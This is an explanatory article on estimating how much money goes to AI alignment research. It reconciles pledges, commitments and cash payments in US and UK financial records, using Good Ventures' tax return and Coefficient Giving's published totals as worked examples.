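# How much money goes to AI alignment research, and who supplies it: what financial records show

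## What counts as alignment money, and which records show it

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Foundations, wealthy individuals, governments and AI companies pay for it. No statistical agency adds up their spending, so anyone who wants a total has to build one from tax returns, grant lists, annual accounts and announcements.

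Estimates of alignment funding vary widely. Some of the difference comes from scope, since one person may count only money for alignment researchers while another includes policy institutes and training courses. Much of the rest comes from timing. A foundation may promise a gift in one year and pay it over the next three, and the recipient may still be using it for salaries in the fourth. Some of the money does not appear in any public record.

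### Four categories, each wider than the last

The narrowest category is strict alignment research, which studies how to specify what a system should aim at, how to train it to aim at that, and how to tell whether the training worked. Hardly any financial records list it separately. One small exception is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders that the grant platform Manifund keeps up to date.

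Wider technical safety covers alignment research and related work on interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do), control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could cause), robustness and security. Funders that call for scientific proposals mostly use this category. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, put $10 million into AI safety research in 2025, using a similar definition.

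A broader definition also counts governance work, which covers law, policy, standards and international agreements. The broadest definition adds field-building, which means courses, fellowships, offices and events that draw people into the field, and it gives the largest total. The big funders' databases and the guides for donors generally use this broadest definition. When a figure is labeled "AI safety" without further explanation, it is safer to assume that it does too.

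The boundaries are less clear than this suggests. *A genealogy of AI safety* sorts about 115 organisations and groups field-building with governance. It also groups value learning and agent foundations, which many people would call the core of alignment, with forecasting and strategy rather than with technical safety. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) divided the field into technical, strategy and outreach work. It left out computer scientists who study verification or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. It also noted that one organisation teaching rationality might account for more than a tenth of all AI safety spending in 2017, though whether to count that money as AI safety spending is a judgement call.

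Often a grant cannot be divided between alignment research and other work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports more than $30 million in commitments to the research nonprofit FAR.AI during 2025, for research and field-building together. General support is even harder to divide, because the recipient may spend it on anything it does. A funder's total can also overstate its alignment spending by including other causes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $75 million in 2025, of which a little over $60 million went to AI safety. Manifund expects $100 million from the Swiss funder Macroscopic in 2026, but that figure is based on a target covering all of Macroscopic's focus areas, including animal welfare.

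Some gifts are not money. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its table. At that valuation, the gift would come to $50 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's older funders, gave in 2025.

### From pledge to spending

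A pledge is a public statement of how much a donor plans to give, often made before anyone has chosen the recipients. A commitment is a decision to give a set sum to a particular recipient, and funders usually count it in full on the date of the decision, even if the payments are spread over several years. A disbursement is the payment itself. Spending comes last, when the recipient uses the money to pay a salary or a computing bill.

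Journalists and funders use these words loosely, and the amounts at different stages can differ enormously. One recent example is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. Associated Press (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had "committed" $25 billion to health research and to reducing the risks of AI, with no timetable. That is a pledge in the terms used here. At the time, $40.5 million was on its way to more than 200 nonprofits. In March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026). It had made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026).

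By late September 2026 the foundation had announced $815 million across seven commitments, approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. Manifund, which takes these figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, adds that the foundation counts approved agreements, not cash paid, toward its $1 billion goal. A news report that autumn could therefore have correctly given $25 billion, $1 billion, $815 million or $200 million, depending on what it counted. It is unclear how much of any of these sums is alignment money, because the foundation also funds medicine and civil society, and by 1 November it had not published a list of its grants for AI risks.

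Some pledged money apparently never arrives. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund believes this funding never materialised, and the statement is no longer on the fund's website.

Even when a grant has actually been awarded, the work it funds happens later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015. When AI Impacts estimated the field's size, it tried to count money when the work was done, so it assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the remaining 32 percent later. University administration alone usually delayed the money by several months.

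### One grant in several sets of books

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the records. In January 2025, a US private foundation approves an unconditional $3 million grant to a small alignment laboratory that is a US charity. The foundation pays $1 million immediately and $1 million in each of the next two Januaries. The laboratory needs time to hire, so it spends the grant slowly at first and continues into a fourth year.

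The foundation files Form 990-PF, the yearly public return for private foundations, and the laboratory files Form 990, the return for most larger US nonprofits. Both use accrual accounting, which records a grant when the funder promises it rather than when the funder pays it, as cash accounting does. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Record | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
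| Funder's grant database | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Form 990-PF, expenses per books (column a) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Form 990-PF, cash disbursements (column d) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Form 990-PF, list of grants approved for future payment | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Form 990-PF, grants payable at year-end | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory's Form 990, contributions received | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory's actual spending from the grant | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

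A chart of the database would show funding falling sharply after 2025, even though every row is correct and the laboratory's spending from the grant nearly tripled over the same years.

The accrual rows follow a rule set out in *Conditional Versus Unconditional Multi Year Grants* (2026), by the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies. Under this rule, the foundation books the full expense when it awards the grant, along with a liability that shrinks with each instalment. The firm stresses that a payment schedule alone does not make a grant conditional. The later payments must also depend on a measurable hurdle, and the foundation must have a right to get its money back or be released from paying. If the laboratory had needed to clear such a hurdle before each later payment, both sides would have booked those payments only as it did so, and the accrual rows would look much more like the cash row.

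The table does not show that accountants record distant payments at their present value. At a discount rate of 5 percent, they record the $1 million due in January 2027 as about $907,000 in January 2025, then add the remaining $93,000 over the following two years. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, accepts similar treatment by recipients. According to its *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, when calculating its public support, a charity that uses accrual accounting can count a three-year pledge at present value in the first year.

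Form 990-PF is unusually helpful because it includes both kinds of accounting. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* say that column (a) follows the foundation's books, while column (d) is always on a cash basis, whatever method the books use. Column (d) is therefore the one to use for disbursements. The form also lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved for future payment. The second list covers only that year's approvals, so it omits the $1 million still unpaid at the end of 2026. It is easy to double-count by adding the two lists together every year. In the example, this gives $3 million for 2025 and $1 million for each of the next two years, a total of $5 million for a $3 million grant.

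Official statistics have the same problem. Some tables in the IRS's *SOI Tax Stats* report grants paid on a cash basis only, while others use the amounts recorded in each foundation's own books.

The bottom row of the example matters most for research, but no public record contains it. A Form 990 divides a charity's expenses among programmes, management and fundraising, but not by grant. If the laboratory had other supporters, no outsider could tell whose money paid which researcher. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (called Open Philanthropy until that November), made a real grant of this kind to BlueDot Impact, giving it $25.6 million in general support over three years. BlueDot trains people for AI safety and also makes its own grants, so some of the same dollars may appear again as regranting.

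### The records and their rules

| Record | Who must file | Usual delay | Can the public see donors' names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | US tax-exempt organisations, other than private foundations, with gross receipts of $200,000 or more or assets of $500,000 or more | 4½ months after year-end, 10½ with an extension | Generally no |
| Form 990-PF | US private foundations of any size | Same | Yes, for gifts of $5,000 or more |
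| UK charity accounts | Registered charities in England and Wales with income above £25,000 | Up to 10 months after year-end | Only if the charity chooses |
| UK company accounts | All limited companies | Up to 9 months after year-end for private companies | No |
| Grant databases | Nobody; publication is voluntary | Weeks to years after the decision | The funder's name, not always the people behind it |
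| Funders' letters and posts | Nobody | Whenever the funder likes | Same |
| Government award databases | Public agencies, for all but small awards | Usually weeks after the award | Yes, the agency's |
| US securities filings | Companies with publicly traded shares, and a few large private ones | About 3 months after year-end for the annual report | Not applicable |

An IRS filing chart gives the US size limits. Organisations under the limits for the full return may file a shorter one, and those with receipts normally at or below $50,000 need only send an electronic postcard. A project without its own legal status files nothing, and its money appears in the return of its fiscal sponsor, the registered charity that receives funds on its behalf.

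The delays are longer than they look. If a foundation's accounting year starts in July, a grant it pays in July 2025 belongs to the year ending June 2026. With the automatic six-month extension, the return for that year is due in mid-May 2027, 22 months after the payment. The IRS then has to process and release it. Most researchers read the returns on Nonprofit Explorer, a free site run by the news organisation ProPublica. The Good Ventures Foundation pays many of Coefficient Giving's grants, and the newest entry on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year to June 2024. Tax returns are a good source on past funding, but the field's funding changes too fast for them to show current levels well.

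Several alignment organisations and funders have British legal entities, so the UK rules matter. The £25,000 threshold in the table applied through 2025. Charitable incorporated organisations, a common legal form, file accounts whatever their income. A charity that is also a company files with both the Charity Commission and the company registry. Larger charities' accounts can be more informative than a Form 990, since the notes on restricted funds often name the funder and the project. Company accounts give much less detail, and a small company can leave its profit and loss account out of the public copy.

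Grant databases are the fastest detailed source, and most estimates of the field rely on them. A typical entry gives the recipient, date, amount and a one-line purpose. Each funder chooses its own categories, so searching by category can miss money. For example, the Packard Foundation, a large US foundation, made two grants to support dialogues among scientists on AI safety. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry lists $300,000 from 2025 under "Special Initiatives" and $150,000 from 2026 under a programme for democracy and rights.

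Databases also change over time. Manifund found that the 2025 total for one Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to $85 million over two weeks in September 2026, apparently because staff had moved or re-dated grants. A $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving announced in July was still missing from its database on 1 November. It seems wise to note the date one read a database and to treat its totals for recent years as lower bounds.

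Funders' letters and blog posts can cover grants that the databases omit, but the funder chooses what to include. Coefficient Giving's annual letter, for example, put its 2025 giving at more than $1 billion across all its causes. Manifund's 2026 estimates for Longview ($200 million) and the Astralis Foundation, a European funder ($100 million), both trace back to recruitment material that survives only in archived copies.

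Government databases such as USAspending in the United States list the agency, the recipient and the amount, and they distinguish money an agency has promised from money it has paid. But it can be hard to tell which awards fund alignment research, since an abstract about "trustworthy" or "robust" AI may describe something else. Company filings are the least useful records, because they give total spending on research and development, normally with no separate line for safety, and a privately held AI company may not have to file them.

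### Why foundations name their donors and charities need not

Every US 501(c)(3) organisation, whether a foundation or an ordinary charity, must report its large contributors to the tax authority, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). But section 6104(b) of the tax code, quoted in Caplin & Drysdale's *IRS Form 990 Disclosure*, bars the government from releasing contributors' names, except those of contributors to private foundations and political organisations. The same rule and exceptions apply to the copies that organisations hand out themselves, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. A 1998 law brought private foundations under the general rules for giving out annual returns, according to the IRS's *Private Foundation Disclosure Rules*, but their contributors' names stay public under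 IRS guidance.

Donor disclosure rules probably differ because a single donor is more likely to control a private foundation than a public charity. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company, which takes a tax deduction and often continues to run the foundation. Tax law therefore treats a substantial contributor as a "disqualified person" and taxes self-dealing between the foundation and such people. Outsiders can hardly check for self-dealing without knowing who the contributors are. A public charity normally has to show broad support, which reduces the risk of control by one donor, so the law gives more weight to its donors' privacy. The US Supreme Court also favored donor privacy in 2021, when it struck down California's requirement that charities give their donor lists to the state, on grounds of freedom of association.

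A foundation's tax return lists the people who gave it money and the laboratories it funded. A laboratory's return gives total contributions but not the donors' names, so readers can trace alignment money from funder to recipient but seldom from recipient to funder. An individual who gives directly to a laboratory, or through a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation), can stay out of the public record entirely.

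## One foundation's tax return: Good Ventures, July 2022 to June 2023

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011. Its foundation pays many of the grants made by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, so the foundation's tax returns are the best official record of what that funder has paid. The Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* (Form 990-PF) for July 2022 to June 2023 lists every grant with its recipient, purpose and amount. Most of the money went to other causes, such as malaria, air pollution and the welfare of farmed chickens. To find the alignment money, a reader has to go through the list line by line and decide which grants to count.

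The return also lists two contributors to the foundation. Moskovitz gave $1.91 billion during the year, nearly all of it in publicly traded shares received on 15 June 2023, and the foundation ended the year with assets of $5.86 billion. The Future of Life Institute gave $161,864. That payment is odd, since the institute is itself a nonprofit that funds AI safety work, and the return gives no reason for it.

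US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year. Good Ventures' minimum was $196.8 million, and it distributed $337.7 million, including administrative costs, so the legal minimum is a poor guide to how much the foundation chose to give.

### Two totals for one year

On the accrual basis, the foundation made $369.4 million of grants. On the cash basis, it made $320.9 million. The gap is $48.4 million, and most of the explanation is on the balance sheet, where grants payable (money promised but not yet paid) rose from $141.3 million to $188.2 million. The figures should fit together like this, in millions of dollars:

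opening grants payable + grants booked − cash paid = closing grants payable

141.3 + 369.4 − 320.9 = 189.8

The reported closing figure is $1.6 million lower than that, and the return does not itemise the difference. Cancelled or revised promises could account for it, but it is too small to matter here.

The return also lets us estimate how much of the cash went to grants promised in earlier years. It lists $134.7 million of grants approved during the year for later payment. If that list uses the same amounts as the foundation's books, the foundation paid the other $234.7 million of newly booked grants within the year, and the remaining $86.3 million of cash went to earlier promises. That is more than a quarter of the total, so the cash figure partly reflects decisions the foundation's directors made before July 2022.

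The higher accrual total is weak evidence about AI funding. More than a quarter of the list of future payments is one $36 million promise to the US Agency for International Development, and other large items include $12.75 million for malnutrition and $10 million for phasing out coal. About $28 million is recognisably for AI work or for organisations that do a lot of it. Of that, $23.8 million is for the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, and only $1.1 million is for identifiable technical research. No item on the list mentions alignment or AI safety.

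### Counting the AI lines

The tally below uses the list of grants paid during the year, whose total equals the cash figure. It leaves out payments to individuals. Each row includes everything in the rows above it, plus more lines from the list.

| What the row adds | Lines | Amount added | Running total | Share of all cash grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose names alignment, misalignment or AI safety | 15 | $6.0 million | $6.0 million | 1.9% |
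| Other recognisable technical research | 15 | $6.9 million | $12.9 million | 4.0% |
| General support to the Center for AI Safety | 2 | $9.2 million | $22.1 million | 6.9% |
| A Redwood Research co-working space, Epoch, and computing trends at MIT | 3 | $11.0 million | $33.1 million | 10.3% |
| RAND, the Horizon Institute and Georgetown's CSET | 6 | $56.4 million | $89.5 million | 27.9% |
| Smaller policy lines that name AI or computing power | 9 | $3.1 million | $92.6 million | 28.9% |

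The total in the last row is about 15 times the total in the first. Every figure comes from the same return for the same year, so the whole difference comes from what each row counts.

The narrowest count is the easiest to defend, but it includes some field-building as well as research. Its largest items are $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, $1 million to New York University for alignment research on language models, and $979,080 to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, for alignment theory. The field-building grants include $250,000 for the office of a Harvard AI safety team, $146,165 for a course that trains alignment engineers, and $11,140 for a fellowship. A $500,000 grant to Stanford covers both, since its purpose is alignment research "in order to build a pipeline for young researchers."

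Adding other technical work requires judgement about what safety researchers study. Projects on language model honesty, interpretability and detecting deception seem clear enough to include. The largest item is $2.1 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. A $343,235 grant to Carnegie Mellon University is harder to place because its stated purpose is just "AI research." The table includes it because this funder was probably not paying for ordinary AI research. It leaves out a $250,000 grant to the University of Chicago for "complementary AI," which could well be economics. Reversing both choices would lower the $12.9 million total by less than $0.1 million.

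The Center for AI Safety received two payments of general support totaling $9.2 million, which is more than the total in the narrowest count. The center does technical research, advocacy and field-building, so only part of the money should count as research. The return doesn't break the payments down by activity, so a careful estimate would probably use the center's own accounts to split them.

The three lines in the fourth row are ambiguous for different reasons. Redwood Research is an AI safety laboratory, but its $3 million was for running a co-working space for people working on the long-run future of humanity. Epoch studies trends in AI, which is useful background for safety work but is not itself safety work. The $6 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was for research on "AI and computing trends and impacts." That grant alone is almost as large as the narrowest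 count.

Three policy organisations account for the biggest jump in the table's totals. RAND received $26.7 million, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government, received $11.8 million. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received $17.9 million, the largest single payment in the return. Their combined $56.4 million exceeds the $33.1 million for everything above them in the table. None of the three works only on AI, and the return lists a separate $1.2 million grant for a CSET project on risky biotechnology research. The last two totals are therefore better described as "AI safety and policy, plus some other security work" than as AI safety.

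A broader count could also include $2.5 million to the US National Science Foundation, $2 million in general support to a Cambridge effective altruism group, and $850,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. The $850,000 is separate from the funding for the center's small AI safety fellowship. Including all of these would bring the total to nearly $98 million.

### Keywords, recipients and misleading labels

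Two quick ways to do this tally both give wrong results for this return. One is to search the purpose column for keywords. A search for "align" returns two grants to the Federation of American Scientists, totaling $408,238, for fellowships "aligned with long-term societal impacts of AI and biosecurity." These are policy fellowships, and "aligned" has its everyday meaning.

The same search can also miss alignment grants because text copied from the PDF sometimes splits the word into "AL IGNMENT." It skips three lines totaling $2.1 million, including the grant to the Alignment Research Center. The machine-readable versions of returns that ProPublica describes should avoid this problem.

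The alternative is to count only the money given to organisations that specialise in AI safety. Six recipients on the list clearly do: AI Safety Support, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Modulo Research and Redwood Research. They received $15.1 million, including Redwood's $3 million for the co-working space. But this method misses 61 percent of the money in the narrowest count, which went to universities, effective altruism groups and fiscal sponsors. Universities received $2.9 million of that $6 million.

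Recipients with similar names are also easy to confuse. The ARC Research Institute in Palo Alto, which received $3 million in general support, is almost certainly the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation. The Alignment Research Center, which people in the field often call "ARC," is listed separately, with an address in Covina. Counting the Palo Alto grant as alignment funding would raise the narrowest total by half.

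One organisation can also appear under several names. The University of Toronto is listed once with "The" and once without, so its two AI grants are dozens of entries apart in an alphabetical list. The Centre for Effective Altruism, its US counterpart and two Effective Ventures foundations belong to one group of affiliated charities. The list of grants doesn't include recipients' tax identification numbers, so someone has to match the names by hand.

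Misclassifying grants labelled "general support" would distort the total more than misclassifying any others. RAND received $26.7 million in four payments, all with that label. It studies defence, health, education and much else, and the word "AI" does not appear in any of the four entries. A keyword search would therefore miss the full amount, but counting all grants to a list of AI policy organisations might include it all.

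The $2.5 million grant to the National Science Foundation has the same label, with another $2.5 million approved for later. A private foundation would be unlikely to make a small unrestricted gift to a federal agency that spends billions of dollars a year, so the money was most likely for a research programme on safe AI systems that the agency ran with Open Philanthropy. If so, the grant belongs much nearer the top of the table than its label suggests.

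Fiscal sponsors present the opposite problem, because the return states the purpose clearly but the recipient's name gives no hint of it. The Players Philanthropy Fund in Maryland received $463,693 for work on misalignment in language models, but the return does not name the researchers who did it. The fund's six other lines include grants for a database of AI incidents and an essay contest, and $788,000 for starting new animal charities. Someone scanning the recipients for AI laboratories would skip the fund, and someone who knew it had received alignment money might wrongly count its entire $1.5 million.

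Epoch's grant similarly went to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that received $1.96 million for "Epoch's work on AI-related topics." The return also lists Rethink Priorities as one of the foundation's five highest-paid contractors, with $690,000 for "project consulting." That payment is not in the grant list, and it is unclear whether any of it concerned AI.

The return doesn't give enough detail to classify some grants. MIT received $2.6 million for "research and lab support," and the University of Tübingen received $575,000 for the same purpose. Stanford received two payments of $110,264 for "postdoctoral research." These grants could be for machine learning or biology, both of which the foundation funds at universities.

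### Matching the return to the grant database

Good Ventures also publishes a downloadable list of its awards, the *Grants Database*, which has 2,289 entries. Each entry lists the award's title, organisation, topic, month and amount. The tax return's main list has no titles, topics or dates, but matching it to the database can supply many of them.

The database counts a multi-year award in full, while the return lists the amount paid during the year separately from the amount approved for future payment. For a grant that started during the year, those two amounts should add up to the database figure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $1,533,869 for AI policy and governance, with a further $3,282,841 approved for later. The database should therefore list $4,816,710, a total that the return doesn't show.

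When two lines on the return add up to a round sum, they are probably part of the same grant. Northeastern University was due $355,870 and then $244,130 for work on interpretable control of AI, a total of exactly $600,000. One payment to RAND of $666,667 and a promised $1,333,333 add up to $2 million. RAND's four payments and five future instalments total exactly $50.5 million, which suggests that the foundation approved all of them that year. If so, its new commitments to RAND were almost twice the $26.7 million it paid in cash.

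The method fails for grants that began in an earlier accounting year. Metaculus, a forecasting company, received an instalment of $2.75 million that has no matching future payment. A schedule at the back of the return shows that this was the second half of a $5.5 million grant. The foundation had approved the grant in May 2022 and paid the first half immediately.

This schedule exists because a foundation that gives to an organisation other than a public charity usually has to check how the recipient spends the money. Public records generally do not show spending from a particular grant, but this schedule does for some grants. Metaculus reported in March 2023 that it had spent $1.6 million of the $5.5 million. Modulo Research, a British company, received $257,049 in November 2022 for AI safety work and had not yet reported any spending. The schedule covers little alignment money, because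 most of that money goes to charities and universities.

The database helps most with topics. The MIT line on computing trends is ambiguous in the return, but Open Philanthropy lists a later MIT grant, "AI Trends and Impacts Research (2025)," among its AI grants, which is some evidence that the funder regards this work as part of its AI programme. Good Ventures also lists a June 2025 award of $8.3 million to the Center for a New American Security under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." Both awards came two years or more after the payments in this return, so they show how the funder thinks about these recipients' work, but not what any earlier payment was for.

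The topics are not definitive, however. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, has a $140,382 grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and a $954,911 grant for the same kind of camps under "Global Catastrophic Risks." BlueDot Impact's $25.6 million grant is also in the second category. Filtering the database for AI risk alone would miss the two larger grants.

### Payments to people

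The return lists 202 payments to individuals, totalling $8.5 million. Nearly all are scholarships, and a few are small prizes. Some of these payments clearly support research, but most tallies of AI safety funding start from organisations and would leave out payments to individuals.

Twenty-five payments from an AI fellowship programme are the easiest to identify. They ranged from $10,000 to $140,227 and totalled $1.7 million. The return does not show whether the fellows worked on safety, but if they all did, including these payments would raise the total for technical research from $12.9 million to $14.6 million.

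Other programme names are less specific. Thirty-five payments, totalling about $1 million, came from a "long-term future" scholarship programme, which could include AI safety students as well as people studying pandemics or philosophy. Another 69 payments, totalling $2.6 million, are listed only as educational or research scholarships, with no programme name.

An organisation's address can help identify which institution received the money. For individuals, the return always gives the foundation's own address, so it does not show where they were studying. Looking people up by name would be slow, and somewhat intrusive for the sake of classifying a few million dollars. It seems better to report the identifiable AI fellowships separately and leave the rest unclassified.

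The return also contains almost no information about the people who chose the grants. The foundation had no employees, and its directors took no pay. It paid $14.4 million to a company called Philanthropic Services Corp for grant administration. The share spent on evaluating AI grants is unknown.

### The June year-end and the next return

Good Ventures' accounting year runs from July to June, which makes comparisons with other funders awkward. The return uses the 2022 version of the form, but ProPublica labels it 2023, the year the period ended. Someone combining sources could easily put the money in the wrong year or count it twice.

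The period also includes November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a major new source of AI safety funding was lost. The return cannot show whether Good Ventures paid more to AI safety groups afterwards, because it gives no dates for grants paid outside the special schedule. The database is more useful here because it gives the month of each award, although payment may come later.

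ProPublica also summarizes the next return, for the year to June 2024, so the accrual and cash measures can be compared over time. The figures below are for the whole foundation, in millions of dollars.

| Year to June | Total expenses per books | Charitable disbursements, cash | Liabilities at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 226.7 | 168.4 | 104.5 |
| 2022 | 405.9 | 343.6 | 154.7 |
| 2023 | 423.4 | 337.7 | 215.6 |
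| 2024 | 377.2 | 377.4 | 175.4 |

In the year to June 2023, expenses rose by 4 percent while cash disbursements fell by 2 percent. The next year, expenses fell by 11 percent while disbursements rose by 12 percent. Whether the foundation's spending rose in either year therefore depends on which column is used. ProPublica's headline figure is total expenses, which would suggest that spending fell in 2024.

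Part of the difference is that expenses include taxes and investment costs, which are not giving. Taxes alone were $33.3 million in the year to June 2023. The fall in liabilities also suggests that in 2024 the foundation was paying off old promises faster than it was making new ones.

Grantable (2026), a site for grant seekers, counts 493 grants worth $357.5 million in 2024. That total is consistent with the cash disbursements in the table after subtracting administrative costs, and would be about 11 percent more than the previous year's $320.9 million. Finding out how much of the increase went to AI would take another line-by-line tally. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* put the foundation's giving for international development at $203.4 million in 2024. The two figures may not cover the same twelve months, but development probably accounted for more than half of the total.

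Good Ventures has probably filed a newer return as well. Siviq, which indexes the people named in nonprofits' returns, lists Tuna twice under 2024 for the Good Ventures Foundation. One entry gives her the additional title of board chair, which doesn't appear in the return for the year to June 2024.

### The couple's other legal entities

Even a complete tally of this return would not cover all the couple's giving, because Tuna is an officer or board member of several other organisations that file their own returns. Siviq's entries for 2024 include the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Coefficient Giving Advisors and a research charity listed as "Coefficient Giving Reserch." The index uses the charity's new name even for returns from 2018, so a search for the old name could miss them.

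Of these, the Good Ventures Foundation return mentions only the action fund, because the form requires foundations to disclose only related organisations that are not charities. The fund is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity. If the couple paid for lobbying on AI policy, the fund would be a natural place for the money to appear. The foundation reported no transfers to the fund that year, so adding the two organisations' grants together should not count the same money twice.

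Tuna is also on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose legal name is The Clear Fund. GiveWell raises money from many donors, so counting its grants as hers would be wrong. An index of directors can help find related entities, but someone still has to check who finances and controls each one.

Until 2018, a second charity called Good Ventures was based at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. According to Impala, another nonprofit data site, it paid $99.3 million to four grantees in 2018 and has since closed. The Good Ventures foundation itself disbursed only $39.3 million in cash in the year to June 2018. A chart built from the foundation's returns alone would therefore miss what may have been most of the couple's giving that year, and would exaggerate the growth afterwards. But adding the two charities' figures together would count some money twice if one of the four grantees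 was the foundation itself, or another fund that later passed the money on.

None of these returns has to include gifts that Moskovitz and Tuna make personally or through a company with no tax exemption.

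## One funder's published totals: Coefficient Giving, 2024 to 2026

Good Ventures' tax returns appear too late to show what Coefficient Giving, the couple's main adviser, has done recently. For 2024 onwards, the best evidence is Coefficient Giving's own letters, blog posts and grant database. These sources support very different totals, even for a single year.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, gives the lowest figures for technical AI safety grants: $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Its September blog post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), gives $168 million and $351 million for the same two years, but those totals combine technical safety, security and field-building.

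Outsiders have made their own counts from the grant database. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a guide for people seeking grants, puts the funder's 2024 total at $63.6 million. Manifund estimated $400 million for 2025.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety (chief executive's letter) | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4-fold |
| Technical safety, security and field-building (September 2026 post) | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1-fold |
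| Outsiders' counts from public grants | $63.6 million | $400 million | Not comparable |

The funder's two growth rates can both be right. If the wider totals include all the technical grants, the technical share rose from 27 percent to 45 percent, while everything else grew from $122 million to $194 million, or about 1.6-fold. The two outside counts are a poor measure of growth because different people made them, using different definitions. Dividing one by the other would suggest growth of more than sixfold.

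Technical grants also grew from a low base. In Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Berger wrote that technical spending in 2024 had been too slow because senior staff were hard to hire and earlier technical grants had been disappointing. The funder then invited research proposals, planning to give at least $40 million, and gave far more. The 3.4-fold increase is therefore partly a correction, and projecting it forward would be risky.

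### Why the 2024 figures differ

The gap between $46 million and $168 million is the easiest to explain. Both figures come from the funder, which knows about its own unpublished grants, so late publication and secrecy should not explain the gap. Almost all of the $122 million must come from differences in what each figure covers.

Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants in May 2024, totalling $2.4 million, for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. The funder filed them under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its field-building programme, and not under AI risk. It put a $2.16 million general support grant to FAR.AI in the same category, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, a copy of the funder's entry. FAR.AI runs its own research laboratory, so the $46 million probably leaves out some money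 that paid for technical research.

It also includes a lot of work that is not alignment research. Open Philanthropy reported that its technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents in 2024. These tests measure what agents can do, and governments and AI companies use some of them to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. If the $46 million includes all of that money, about $21 million remains for interpretability, alignment and all other technical work. The funder has not published a figure for alignment alone.

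The outsider's $63.6 million is harder to classify. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted work on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and left out subjects such as privacy and fairness. This definition includes more than technical safety. For example, the post names Epoch among the funder's AI safety grantees, while the funder credited Epoch's support to its governance and policy team.

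At least $17.6 million of the total must have gone to something other than technical safety, which puts a lower limit on the effect of scope. This figure assumes that the database already showed every technical grant when the author did the count in January 2025. If any were still missing, the amount for other work must have been larger.

Late publication would have made the outsider's count too low, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap between $63.6 million and $168 million. If the funder gave at an even pace and the last three months of grants were missing, the full-year figure would be about $85 million. Late publication could explain the whole gap only if the count missed 62 percent of the money, or about seven and a half months of grants at that pace. A burst of large grants late in the year could make that more plausible, but it seems more likely that the author left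 out much of the field-building money, especially if the count relied on the funder's own AI risk category.

Revisions add some further uncertainty. The funder changed the amount of FAR.AI's April 2024 grant in July 2025, six months after the outsider's count. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs* lists a grant of £298,384, "approximately $589,903", which implies an exchange rate of almost two dollars to the pound, higher than it has been for many years. The entry also notes a change to the amount in May 2025, so someone probably updated the dollar figure but not the pound figure.

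Open Philanthropy's own technical total also changed slightly, from "roughly $50 million" to $46 million in the letter a year later. The difference could be due to rounding, or to cancelled or reclassified grants.

The outsider's post puts the funder's AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million, the same as the funder's technical total for 2024. These figures are easy to confuse, but they match by coincidence and cover different years and different kinds of work.

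Coefficient Giving has not said how the $122 million in its 2024 totals divides between security and field-building, or whether that figure includes any grants for AI policy. It is also unclear how much of that year's AI money came from donors other than Good Ventures.

### What the grant database leaves out

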